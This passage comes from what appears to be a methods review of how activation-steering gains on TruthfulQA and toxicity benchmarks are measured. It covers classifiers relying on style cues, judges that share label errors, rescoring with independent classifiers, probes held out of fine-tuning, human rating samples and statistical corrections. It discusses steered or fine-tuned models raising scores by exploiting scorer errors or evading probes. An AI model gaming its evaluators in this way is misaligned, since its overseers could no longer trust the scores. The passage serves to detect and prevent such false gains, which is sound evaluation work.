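The classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B chose the false answer nearly three times out of four, where guessing would choose it half the time, so it was following the style more than the content. Training it on a random subset the same size as the cleaned one did not improve its accuracy, so the improvement from cleaning came from removing the cues, not from using less data. On the natural set, cleaning made no significant difference to any of the nine models.

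The test shows that these classifiers rely on style, but it doesn't show how often this causes errors in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately reversed several cues at once. Even after cleaning, two of the five classifiers still did worse than guessing, perhaps because of cues outside the six features. Some of the flipped answers may also be confusing in themselves. In an automatic check of 111 pairs, the false answer's meaning seemed to have shifted in 40 when the model restyled it, although the researchers verified the labels of all the pairs they kept.

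Nobody has published a flipped-cue test of ITI's vectors or of GPT-judge. The vectors are the more obvious concern, because ITI's probes are the same kind of classifier, trained on the same kind of data. GPT-judge may depend less on style, because its input includes the question and more than two-thirds of its training examples are answers from language models, which need not follow the style of the reference answers. Anyone with a working copy of such a judge could run it on the 131 pairs in a few minutes.

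If ITI did make a model say "no" more often, GPT-judge could give it a higher score without misjudging any answers. Suppose a model has learned to deny whatever a question suggests. Asked whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack, it correctly answers "no", so its TruthfulQA score would rise even with a perfect judge. But the model also denies that dogs can swim, so it would be wrong to conclude that it has become more truthful in general. Yuan and Vlachos's vector had the same fault, raising accuracy on contradictions mostly by making the model answer "contradiction".

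Testing for this requires questions whose right answer is "yes" or a plain positive statement. TruthfulQA already includes similar questions as controls, which change one to three words in each original question to keep its form but ask for simple trivia or common sense. If steering improves the answers to the original questions but worsens the answers to the controls, the model has learned to contradict.

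Another benchmark may have stronger cues. Namjoo and colleagues applied the same six features to 13 other datasets. On HaluEval QA, the features separate accurate from hallucinated answers almost perfectly, because the hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. A steering vector computed from those labels could mostly encode brevity. A scorer trained on HaluBench would be a poor check on that vector, since HaluBench takes two-thirds of its 14,900 test examples directly from HaluEval QA.

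### The multiple-choice shortcuts and the new version

AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), made an earlier criticism of the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. He showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could in theory get 79.6% of the questions right without seeing them. The tree rules out any answer that implies another, since that answer can't be the only correct one. It also favors the answer that stands out from the rest, because the false answers are often paraphrases of each other.

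These tricks require a model to compare the options. ITI's developers calculated the probability of each answer separately, so the tricks don't explain ITI's multiple-choice results. The criticism matters more for studies that list all the options in the prompt and ask the model to choose.

The TruthfulQA team responded in 2025 with the version that has one true and one false answer per question, which removes both shortcuts. They found that nearly all models did better on it than on the old version. If models had been using the extra options to eliminate answers, the old version should have been easier, so the team concluded that past scores were probably valid. But Namjoo and colleagues found the negation cue in the new version. They also cite a study in which a 4-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on the answer choices alone, got 83% on that version without seeing the questions.

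Their cleaned subset keeps 476 of the 790 pairs, and on it the six features do barely better than chance, at 52.2%. It ranks 14 language models in much the same order as the full set. Computing steering vectors from this subset would be a simple precaution, even if the judge has trained on the full benchmark. A cue contributes to a false gain only if it affects both the vector and the scorer, so removing it from one of them is enough. But the subset changes the mix of topics, keeping only 1 of 10 pairs on politics and 6 of 22 on superstitions but all the pairs on misinformation.

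### The judges that have replaced GPT-judge

OpenAI has been retiring the older models on which researchers built GPT-judge and its successors, so recent steering studies use other judges. Most of these still depend on TruthfulQA's labels:

- **Public Llama judges.** *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* and *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* both use two Llama-2-7B models that the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned on the benchmark, one for truth and one for informativeness.
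- **New judges from the old recipe.** *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, in the way that TruthfulQA's authors recommend. Its steering vectors come from the benchmark's correct and incorrect answers, as ITI's do.
- **Judges that read the reference answers.** *TRACESTEER* (2026) gives a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters the correct reference answers and has it compare each response with them. The judge needs no training on the benchmark, but it may favor responses that resemble the reference answers in wording as well as content.

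Replacing GPT-3 with Llama or GPT-4.1-nano as the judge changes only the errors specific to one judge. Two judges trained on the same answers can both score steering as successful because they learned the same conventions from those answers.

*REAL* instead uses gpt-5-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model, as the judge, without fine-tuning it on TruthfulQA. Gpt-5-mini rated 33.3% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers as true without ITI and 54.6% with it. This 21-point gain suggests that ITI's effect is not peculiar to GPT-judge. But gpt-5-mini rated only 5.3% of the unsteered answers and 6.2% of the steered ones as informative. At most 6.2% of the steered answers can then be both true and informative, so at least 15 of the 21 points came from answers that gpt-5-mini rated as true but uninformative.

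On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a newer model, ITI lowered both the share of answers that gpt-5-mini judged true, from 76.1% to 57.5%, and multiple-choice accuracy, from 40.2% to 24.5%. *REAL* suggests that ITI works poorly on newer models because groups of their attention heads share some components. The two measures also moved in the same direction for Llama-2-7B-Chat, where multiple-choice accuracy rose from 28.5% to 32.8%.

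Informativeness ratings depend heavily on the choice of judge. Even without steering, gpt-5-mini rated only 22.7% of Qwen's answers as informative, while the fine-tuned Llama judge in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* rated more than 96% of a steered Llama-3-8B's answers as informative. The models and prompts differ, but such a wide gap suggests that the two judges apply different standards. True\*informative scores from different judges are therefore not comparable, and a study that changes judges must also rescore the unsteered model.

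## Scoring again with an independent classifier or judge

A second scorer can expose a false gain only if it doesn't share the errors that produced the gain. A classifier trained on the same ratings as the first will usually confirm the result whether or not it is real. Less closely related scorers are more informative, but their agreement doesn't prove that the gain is real, and they may disagree because they measure different things.

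### Why a related classifier is a weak check

Let t again be the ideal score, c the error that comes from the labels and u the error specific to one classifier, and let Δ mark the average change that steering causes. Two scorers that learned from the same labels then measure

first scorer: Δt + Δc + Δu₁

second scorer: Δt + Δc + Δu₂

The difference between the improvements measured by the two classifiers is Δu₁ − Δu₂, so comparing them gives no information about Δc. If steering only stops a model from mentioning gay people, two classifiers that both learned to associate "gay" with toxicity will measure about the same improvement.

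In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) measured how often chatbots gave toxic replies. They scored the replies with Perspective, then checked its labels against two other classifiers and their own judgment. Perspective and ToxicBert, the Detoxify model that Makarov also used, assigned the same label to 96.1% of texts. But by majority vote, three of the researchers judged only 53% of the texts that Perspective flagged to be toxic, and 43% of those that ToxicBert flagged.

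When most texts are harmless, two classifiers can reach high agreement by chance. If each independently flags a random 10% of texts, they will agree on about 82% of all texts (0.9² + 0.1²).

The third classifier, DSC, agreed with Perspective on only 78.9% of texts but had the highest precision, at 0.78. A researcher who chose a second scorer for its agreement with Perspective would have picked the classifier with the lowest precision. However, DSC flagged only 27% of the texts that the authors considered toxic, so steering could remove a lot of real toxicity without changing DSC's score much.

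### Choosing a second scorer

The second scorer should be trained on different texts, rated by different people, from those used for the steering vector and the first scorer. A scorer with a new architecture doesn't meet this condition if it is trained on the old ratings.

The independent classifier or judge should also define the concept differently, because raters who follow the same definition can make the same mistakes on new texts. Definitions are easily reused, as happened with Makarov's commercial judge, JEV, which answers a yes-or-no question about a text with a probability. Makarov's criteria for "yes" included text "likely to make someone leave a discussion", which is almost Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues call that definition contested, citing an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there. Makarov's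 prompt improved on the definition in one way, by telling JEV to answer "no" if a text merely had a sensitive topic or informal wording.

The version of the independent classifier or judge should be fixed. Makarov lists the exact revision of each public classifier, so anyone can run the same one. For JEV, a hosted service, Makarov recorded the version number and scored 300 texts twice. The two scores for each text differed by 0.007 on average.

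Finally, the second scorer should play no part in tuning, so a researcher should run it only after choosing the layer and steering strength. If they change these settings because of its result, it has become part of the tuning, and they need another scorer for the final check.

The main options differ in where their labels come from and whether a researcher can keep a version:

| Scorer | Source of its labels | Definition of harm | Fixed version |
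|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | People, on Jigsaw competition data | Jigsaw's toxicity and its subtypes | Yes, public weights |
| Llama Guard (Meta) | Prompts and responses labeled for Meta | Hazard categories listed in the prompt | Yes, public weights |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | Mostly machine-written texts that people rated | Hate, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content | Yes, public weights |
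| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Largely undisclosed | OpenAI's categories, including hate, harassment and violence | Only while OpenAI offers that version |
| Prompted language model | No dedicated toxicity labels | Whatever the prompt specifies | Yes with public weights, otherwise only while the developer offers it |

For a vector computed from Jigsaw comments, Detoxify fails the first condition. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are better candidates, but their definitions need checking. Llama Guard's standard categories include hate and violent crime but not ordinary insults, so its score may barely change when steering removes insults. ShieldGemma has a harassment category.

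OpenAI's endpoint is convenient, but its relationship to the labeler is unknown. A hosted service can also be shut down, as Perspective soon will be. A prompted language model is the most flexible option. If a language model also labeled the steering data, the judge should come from a different developer and use a different prompt.

A scorer may process only part of a text, so its length limit is also worth checking. According to a study that Hartmann and colleagues cite, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters, a limit its documentation didn't mention. A scorer with this limit would miss any toxic content after the cutoff.

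### Rescoring Makarov's steered text

Makarov's most successful method, which uses 32 clusters, is a good test of rescoring because its vectors and toxic-bert both derive from Jigsaw comments. Makarov also scored the same continuations with the tweet and ToxiGen classifiers and with JEV.

The table compares the cluster method with the difference of means. The toxicity columns give the difference in mean score when both methods use strength 3. The perplexity columns compare the methods at equal toxicity. Makarov estimated how improbable the text would be if the difference of means were applied strongly enough to match the cluster method's toxicity score. Negative numbers favor the cluster method.

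| Scorer | Toxicity, Gemma | Toxicity, Granite | Perplexity, Gemma | Perplexity, Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| toxic-bert | −39% | −61% | −7.2% | −12.5% |
| Offensive tweets | −9% | −18% | −5.5% | −3.2% |
| ToxiGen | −21% (not significant) | −56% | −4.1% | −7.1% |
| JEV | Not reported | Not reported | −4.8% | −6.4% |

Only the ToxiGen classifier on Gemma failed to confirm the lower toxicity. Its estimate of the advantage was larger than the tweet classifier's (21% against 9%) but too noisy to be conclusive, so the failure is not evidence that the advantage was false.

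Percentage drops in mean score aren't directly comparable between scorers. Suppose steering with the difference of means leaves 5% of texts toxic, the cluster method leaves 2.5%, and two scorers both give toxic texts 0.9. The first scorer gives harmless texts 0.005, so its mean score falls from 0.050 to 0.027, a drop of 45%. The second gives harmless texts 0.15, so its mean falls from 0.188 to 0.169, a drop of only 10% for the same improvement.

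For a fairer comparison, the researcher sets a threshold for each scorer so that both flag the same share of the unsteered texts, then uses those thresholds to compare the shares flagged after steering.

The perplexity comparison avoids some of this problem, because every scorer's result is in the same unit. At strengths 2 and 3, the cluster method had lower perplexity under every scorer, but in 11 of 12 cases its advantage was smaller than under toxic-bert. With JEV, the advantage was about half as large as with toxic-bert. This could mean that part of the advantage comes from exploiting toxic-bert's errors. Makarov suggests instead that it comes mainly from removing profanity and slurs, while the ToxiGen classifier is meant to detect hate expressed without them. If so, the gain is real but mostly limited to toxicity that involves profanity and slurs.

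These comparisons test the cluster method's advantage over the difference of means, but not how much of the 85% and 76% reductions from the difference of means itself was real.

Adding more toxicity scorers also won't reveal that a model has stopped writing sensibly. With one setting changed, the cluster method produced repeated fragments such as "of the. the. of the", which toxic-bert scored at 0.002. Any toxicity classifier should rate such text as non-toxic. Perplexity wasn't a clear warning either, since on Gemma it fell from 7.0 to 6.5 as steering became stronger and the text got worse. The share of distinct four-word sequences did reveal the problem, falling to 0.53 compared with about 0.9 for the difference of means.

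### Changing the labeler instead

A researcher can also keep the scorer and replace the labeler. If the gain disappears, it probably depended on the first labeler's peculiarities.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried this on truthfulness in *Steer2Edit*. Their method computes steering vectors as differences of means and uses them to edit the model's weights, so it isn't strictly steering, but labeling errors enter the vectors in the same way.

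Sun and colleagues first had QwQ-32B label 408 of the model's answers to TruthfulQA questions as truthful or hallucinated. They then had Claude Opus 4.6 label the same answers with the same prompt, and recomputed the vectors. The two labelers agreed on 342 answers, or 83.8%. Given how often each chose "truthful", they would have agreed on 52.5% by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, this gives (0.838 − 0.525)/(1 − 0.525) = 0.66. In 55 of the 66 disagreements, Claude labeled the answer hallucinated and QwQ labeled it truthful.

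Both runs used the same scorer, which checked whether the edited model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, assigned a higher probability to a true answer than to a plausible false one.

| Model | TruthfulQA accuracy | Average on three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.3% | 65.8% |
| Edited with QwQ's labels | 53.1% | 62.7% |
| Edited with Claude's labels | 50.6% | 66.3% |

Most of the gain remained with Claude's labels, at 10.3 points compared with 12.8 with QwQ's. The difference is probably not important. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 409 questions, the other half of TruthfulQA, so the two edited models would differ by only ten questions. Sun and colleagues had also tuned the settings with QwQ's labels and did not retune them for Claude's, which favored QwQ. The edit made with Claude's labels lowered scores on the other benchmarks less, so a stronger edit might have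 closed the gap.

Random disagreement between the labelers is unlikely to matter much. If Claude's labels were correct and QwQ's errors random, p would be 222/277 and q would be 11/131, so QwQ's vector would be 72% as long as Claude's. But *Steer2Edit* uses only the vector's direction. Any real difference in the results must therefore come from a change of direction, caused by either differences in the labelers' systematic errors or sampling noise.

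The test makes it unlikely that the gain depends on QwQ alone. It can't rule out an error that both labelers share, or a real correlation in the data. If the model's truthful answers open with "no" more often than its false ones, a vector built from either set of labels will point toward denial. The benchmark's true reference answers have the same tendency, so the score could rise with either labeler.

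### Probes kept out of training

Another kind of second scorer reads a model's activations. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested whether a model trained to lower a probe's toxicity score would learn to evade the probe. They used fine-tuning instead of steering, but the same question arises when a probe guides steering.

The researchers had Gemma-3-1B respond to toxic online comments, labeled the responses with a Detoxify classifier, and trained each probe on 500 of them. For fine-tuning, the model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 comments, and the researchers trained it to prefer the response with the lowest toxicity score over the one with the highest. The scores came from Detoxify in one run, from one probe in another, and from the average of ten probes in a third.

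They then tested two kinds of probe that were not used in the fine-tuning. Held-out probes were trained on the original model's activations, and retrained probes on the fine-tuned model's. The table gives their AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random toxic response above a random non-toxic one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Source of the training scores | Responses Detoxify flagged | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
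|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The original model's rate was 23%. After training on probe scores, the held-out probes still detected toxic responses well, so the model had not merely learned to evade detection by the probes used in training. But these results come from one training run and 100 test prompts, so the gap between 11% and 14% is three responses.

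The probes were not fully independent, because Detoxify had labeled the data for all of them. This was true even though their weights pointed in quite different directions, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.25. Detoxify's labels also determined which responses counted as toxic in the AUC test. If Detoxify wrongly flags harmless mentions of Muslims, the test rewards a probe that makes the same mistake. Held-out probes can therefore reveal errors specific to one probe but not errors inherited from the labeler.

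This may also help explain the weak result for the model trained on Detoxify's scores. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on probe scores encourages a model to preserve the features that probes detect. Another possibility is that the responses Detoxify still flagged were mostly borderline or flagged by mistake, which would make them harder for a probe to separate from the rest. Human ratings of those responses would help decide between these explanations.

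To score a steered model with a held-out probe, the researcher should feed the finished text through the unsteered model and apply the probe there. A probe with weights w gives an activation h the score w·h, before conversion to a probability. Steering adds αv to h, which shifts every activation's score by the same amount, αw·v. A probe applied to the steered layer can therefore give a lower toxicity score even if the model writes exactly the same words.

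### A natural experiment with Perspective

Scoring the same text with a changed classifier can give a very different result. Jigsaw has updated Perspective without announcing the changes. When Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), the number of prompts that counted as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%.

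Many of the changes corrected obvious mistakes. The older version gave 0.87 to a sentence that described Semen Padang as an Indonesian football club, and the newer one gave it 0.01. The score for an unfinished sentence about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. The largest increases were mostly for texts with unusual compound swear words. A steering vector computed from the older labels could have pointed away from some foreign names and technical terms, and the older version would have given a model better scores for avoiding them.

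Two months later, the researchers rescored the outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark. The share of outputs classified as toxic changed for 13 models, which changed the rank of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd when its toxic share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. HELM was only about six months old, but it had added models at different times and kept their original scores.

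Detoxification research had the same problem. UDDIA, a method that adjusts a model during generation, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%, but rescoring the same text with a newer version of the classifier gave 23.6%. A new method scored with the newer version could have looked almost 10 points better than UDDIA's published figure without being any better.

Prompts need rescoring too. Studies often score new continuations with a current classifier but keep the original division of RealToxicityPrompts into toxic and non-toxic prompts. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this made models look less toxic than rescoring both prompts and continuations did, especially on toxic prompts, because the current classifier scores many prompts in the old toxic group as non-toxic.

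They recommend that researchers publish their generated texts with the scores and scoring dates, and rescore older outputs before comparing methods. For benchmarks that keep adding models, they suggest a fixed control set of texts that the maintainers would rescore whenever they add a model. If the control set's scores changed, the maintainers would rescore all the earlier models. The same precaution works for any hosted second scorer.

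Even the same version of Perspective can give different results depending on which score researchers use. RealToxicityPrompts used Perspective's score for the whole text, while HELM used its score for the first section that Perspective identified. Researchers who run a second evaluation should record both the version and the score they used.

### Reading agreement and disagreement

If the second scorer has different labels and a different definition, the difference between the two measured changes is

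(Δt₁ − Δt₂) + (Δc₁ − Δc₂) + (Δu₁ − Δu₂).

The first term is new. Each scorer now has its own ideal score, t₁ or t₂, because the two definitions differ. This lets the comparison reveal errors from the labels, but it also means two perfect scorers can disagree.

Concepts that sound similar can differ widely. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that compared Perspective with human ratings of political incivility in tweets from members of the US Congress. Perspective's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier, did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold. Steering that reduced either incivility or the quality Perspective measures could easily leave the other unchanged.

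Agreement between unrelated scorers is good evidence against errors specific to either one, but weaker evidence against errors common to many datasets, such as treating identity terms as signs of toxicity.

When the scorers disagree, the most useful texts to examine are the unsteered ones that only one of them flags. Suppose each scorer flags 100 of 1,000 unsteered texts, with 55 in common. After steering, the first flags 20 continuations of the same prompts and the second flags 60. The researcher should compare the 45 texts that only the first scorer flagged with the steered texts that replaced them. If most of the 45 were harmless mentions of a group and the new texts avoid the subject, at least part of the first scorer's larger drop is not a real improvement. If most were crude insults that a hate-speech classifier isn't meant to detect, the larger drop may reflect a real improvement that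 the second scorer wasn't measuring.

In examples from Si and colleagues, Perspective flagged "it just makes you look silly", which they considered harmless, and missed "i don't know a single black person who is successful", which they considered toxic.

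## Having people rate a sample of steered text

Human ratings can show how much of a steering gain is real, even when the same classifier labeled the training data and scored the output. About 200 texts from the steered model and 200 from the unsteered one are enough to detect a fall in toxicity from 20% to 10%. The raters must not know which model wrote which text. They also need to see texts that the classifier labeled harmless, because any toxicity it missed will be in those texts.

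### Drawing the sample

Both models should continue the same prompts, and the evaluator should shuffle all the continuations and remove anything that identifies the model. A rater who knows a text came from the "detoxified" model may judge it more kindly. Welbl and colleagues shuffled the texts from all their settings, and the raters in the ITI study were also blind.

Raters need the prompt as context but should judge only the continuation. In an example from Welbl and colleagues' instructions, "in nice houses" is harmless by itself but toxic when it completes a sentence about what poor people don't deserve. The researchers generated up to 100 tokens per text because 20 often gave too little context, and they cut each text at its last full sentence because a word cut short can look like a swear word.

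A random sample of detoxified text contains few high-scoring texts, so it gives little information about the classifier's false positives. Welbl and colleagues therefore divided the texts into four score bands, from below 0.25 to above 0.75, and drew 35%, 35%, 15% and 15% of the sample from them. To estimate the overall toxicity rate from such a sample, the evaluator has to multiply the rate that people find in each band by that band's share of all the model's output, then add the results.

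Suppose that 95% of a steered model's texts score below 0.5. People rate 250 of these and find 5 toxic, then rate 50 of the higher-scoring texts and find 30 toxic. The estimated toxicity rate is

0.95 × 5/250 + 0.05 × 30/50 = 0.019 + 0.030 = 4.9%.

Without the weights, it would be 35/300, or 11.7%. Only one in 50 low-scoring texts is toxic, but there are so many low-scoring texts that they account for nearly two-fifths of all toxic text. An evaluator who had people check only the flagged texts would miss those toxic texts. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports an extreme case from outside detoxification, in which a language model checking the work of transaction agents flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

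Too much oversampling makes the estimate of the overall rate less precise. For a fixed number of ratings, that estimate is most precise when each band's share of the sample is proportional to its share of the output times the standard deviation of its human ratings. In the example, this gives the high-scoring band about 16% of the ratings, close to the 50 of 300 used above. Giving it half the ratings would make the overall estimate less precise than sampling in proportion to band size, though it would provide more information about false positives.

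Nobody knows those standard deviations in advance, and guessing them from the classifier's confidence is risky. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou et al., 2026) tested this on datasets where people had already rated every item. Across 19 question-answering systems, allocating ratings by the classifier's confidence changed the mean squared error by anywhere from −49.5% to +71.7%. In the worst case, the classifier was almost certain about its top band, so the rule cut that band's ratings from 25 to 5, but people disagreed with the classifier on nearly a quarter of the items there. A toxicity classifier that gives veiled hate a low score with high confidence would cause the same problem in the lowest band.

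They recommend starting with proportional sampling within score bands. The bands shouldn't be too narrow. With 100 ratings on one of their datasets, five bands per task group gave a more precise result than ten, which left most bands with only two ratings.

### How many texts and how many raters

The number of texts needed depends mainly on the size of the difference. If the sampling is random and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, detecting a fall from 20% toxic to 10% takes about 200 texts from each model. Detecting a fall from 20% to 15%, or from 5% to 2.5%, takes about 900. Sampling by score band or giving both models the same prompts usually lowers these numbers somewhat.

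Extra raters make the judgment of each text more reliable but can't replace extra texts. With 30 raters and 60 texts, the evaluator learns what people think of those 60 texts but little about the rest of the model's output.

Raters, like classifiers, can agree on most texts by chance when few are toxic, so evaluators should report a measure of agreement that corrects for this. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, and it works with any number of raters. Welbl and colleagues report an alpha of 0.48 across all their settings and describe this agreement as fair and similar to that in earlier work on toxicity.

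Sap and colleagues found that knowing about a dialect can change what raters call offensive, so the choice of raters also matters. An evaluation of text that uses a dialect or discusses a group should include raters who know the dialect or belong to the group, and report their ratings separately.

### What to ask besides toxicity

A steered model can become less toxic by writing nonsense or changing the subject, so raters should also judge quality. Welbl and colleagues asked raters whether each continuation was grammatical, whether it was comprehensible, and whether it matched the prompt in style and topic. The last question is the most useful for detecting a change of subject. Texts from the original model scored 0.92 for consistency with the prompt, those produced with both kinds of filtering scored 0.89, and those produced with PPLM scored 0.96. But PPLM's most repetitive outputs had been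 removed before the rating, so its score covers only the remaining texts.

For truthfulness, raters should judge separately whether an answer is true and whether it is informative, since "I have no comment" counts as true but gives no information. In a detoxification study, recording whether each text mentions a social group also helps the evaluator check whether the classifier's false positives are concentrated in those texts.

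### Two human checks from 2026

For the human evaluation in *CausalDetox*, Wang and colleagues used 20 prompts from each of three datasets to compare unsteered Llama-3-8B with two steered versions, one using ITI's method of choosing attention heads and the other using their own. Raters scored fluency from 0 to 2.

| Version | Rated toxic | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.0% | 1.89 |
| ITI's choice of heads | 20.3% | 1.75 |
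| *CausalDetox* | 18.4% | 1.79 |

With *CausalDetox*, the toxicity rate in the human ratings fell by 23% in relative terms. Detoxify's mean score for the same model fell by a similar amount, about 26% averaged over the three datasets. But people rated only 60 texts per version, so the 95% confidence interval for the human result runs from a fall of about 20 percentage points to a rise of about 9. Reliably detecting the observed difference would take about 830 texts per version. The sample is too small to support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the ratings confirm genuine improvements.

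Both raters were co-authors of the paper, so although they didn't know which version they were rating, they knew what result they hoped for. They agreed on 87% of the toxicity ratings, which is about 0.61 after correcting for chance, assuming both called the same share of texts toxic. The reported percentages of 24.0%, 20.3% and 18.4% are also hard to reconcile with the design. Two ratings of 60 texts make 120 ratings per version, and no whole number out of 120 rounds to any of those percentages, so some ratings may be missing.

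*When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (Park, 2026) used far more raters. It compares two prompts for rewriting toxic sentences and involves no activation steering, but it usefully tests whether automatic evaluators detect the differences that people notice. One prompt asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to rewrite the whole sentence respectfully. The other listed the harmful words and asked it to change only those. All 31 raters compared the two rewrites of 60 sentences, in random order and without knowing which prompt had produced which, giving 1,860 judgments.

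The whole-sentence rewrite won on 39 sentences and the local edit on 15, with no clear winner on six. The local edit won 14 to 13 among the 30 sentences that Park classed as strongly toxic, but lost 26 to 1 among the 30 milder ones. Nobody validated the author's classification, so this difference may not reflect severity.

The raters' reasons are more informative than the totals. Raters who preferred the local edit most often said that the whole-sentence rewrite had changed too much, while those who preferred the rewrite most often said that the local edit had left too much harm. One local edit removed a swear word but left in an insult calling the reader "a waste of space". Another changed "a dumb comment" to "a thoughtful comment", which reversed the criticism. A steering vector that mainly suppresses profanity could fail in the first way, and a classifier sensitive to profanity would score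 the result as a success.

Automatic evaluators missed much of this. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also preferred the whole-sentence rewrites overall, but their preferences hardly differed between strong and mild sentences. Where both the raters and the model had a clear preference, GPT-4o agreed with the raters on 67% of sentences and GPT-4o-mini on 69%. But always choosing the whole-sentence rewrite would match the raters on 39 of the 54 sentences with a clear human winner, or 72%. Chance-corrected agreement with the raters was 0.07 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for GPT-4o-mini.

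For the 30 sentences from a public dataset, Park also combined Perspective's toxicity scores with a measure of similarity to the original sentence. The local edit won 87% of comparisons when only similarity counted and 23% when only toxicity did. A researcher could therefore change whether the local edit wins most comparisons by choosing how to weight the two measures.

### Correcting the classifier's rate

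If people have rated some of the texts, the evaluator can use their ratings to correct the classifier's toxicity rate. The correction needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of truly toxic texts that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of harmless texts that it doesn't flag. The flagged texts are a mixture of toxic texts and false positives:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

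Solving for the true rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does for language-model judges, gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from disease screening:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The formula is correct, but it is easy to misuse in a steering study. Here is an invented example with 1,000 texts from a model before steering and 1,000 after:

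| | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic and flagged | 180 | 50 |
| Toxic but missed | 20 | 50 |
| Harmless but flagged | 40 | 9 |
| Harmless and not flagged | 760 | 891 |
| Flagged rate | 22% | 5.9% |
| True toxicity rate | 20% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The flagged rate falls by 73%, while true toxicity falls by only 50%. An evaluator who measured sensitivity and specificity before steering and reuses them gets

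(0.059 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.009 / 0.85 ≈ 1%,

which looks like a 95% fall. The correction has made the error worse. With the error rates measured after steering, the formula gives

(0.059 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.50 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.049 / 0.49 = 10%,

which is the right answer.

When the same classifier labels the training data and scores the result, steering tends to remove the toxicity that the classifier recognizes and leave, or even add, the kind it misses, so the classifier's sensitivity falls. Steering also tends to remove harmless texts that the classifier wrongly flags as toxic, so its specificity rises.

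Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the formula partly because it still works when the true rate differs between the texts people rated and the texts being evaluated. That would suit steering, which is meant to change the true rate. But they assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and steering can easily change both.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows with real models that correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can make the comparison much worse. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions. When Mistral Large judged the answers, Gemma scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Correcting both scores with a single set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval well away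 from zero. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Neither model was steered, but a judge's error rates can differ in the same way between a steered model and its unsteered original.

The formula also fails when the flagged rate is below the assumed false positive rate, because the estimate is then negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the formula to count similar comments in peer reviews, sets negative estimates to zero. Doing the same with the old specificity of 0.95 would make any steering method that brought the flagged rate below 5% appear to have eliminated toxicity.

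False positives matter most when toxicity is rare. If 1% of texts are toxic and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it flags 2.9% of all texts, almost three times the true rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) derives this effect and recommends measuring error rates on a sample drawn in the same way as the main one. If the evaluator has oversampled high-scoring texts, the error rates need weights too. In the earlier example with 300 ratings, 30 of the 35 toxic texts had high scores, which suggests a sensitivity of 86% at a threshold of 0.5, but weighting lowers the estimate to 61%.

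### Combining a few ratings with many scores

When people rate a random sample of steered text to measure the classifier's new error rates, their ratings also provide a direct estimate of the toxicity rate. In the invented example, 300 ratings alone estimate the true rate of 10% with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. Using the same ratings to correct the classifier's rate gives a standard error of 2.2 points, even with unlimited classifier scores, because sensitivity is measured on only about 30 toxic texts. Lee and colleagues found something similar when people compared chatbot answers. Human ratings alone were more precise than the corrected rate for all seven judges they tested, though the correction did better on an easier benchmark.

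Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the scores. It takes the classifier's rate over all texts and adds the average difference between people and the classifier on the texts that people rated:

estimate = flagged rate, all texts + (human toxicity rate − flagged rate, rated texts).

Suppose 10% of 10,000 steered texts are toxic, but the classifier flags only 5.9% of the 10,000. People rate a sample of 300 that happens to include too many openly toxic texts, so they find 12% of the sample toxic and the classifier flags 8% of it. The human ratings alone would give an estimate of 12%. The combined estimate is 5.9 + (12 − 8) = 9.9%, which is much closer to the true rate because it uses the classifier's scores on all 10,000 texts to correct for the unusual sample.

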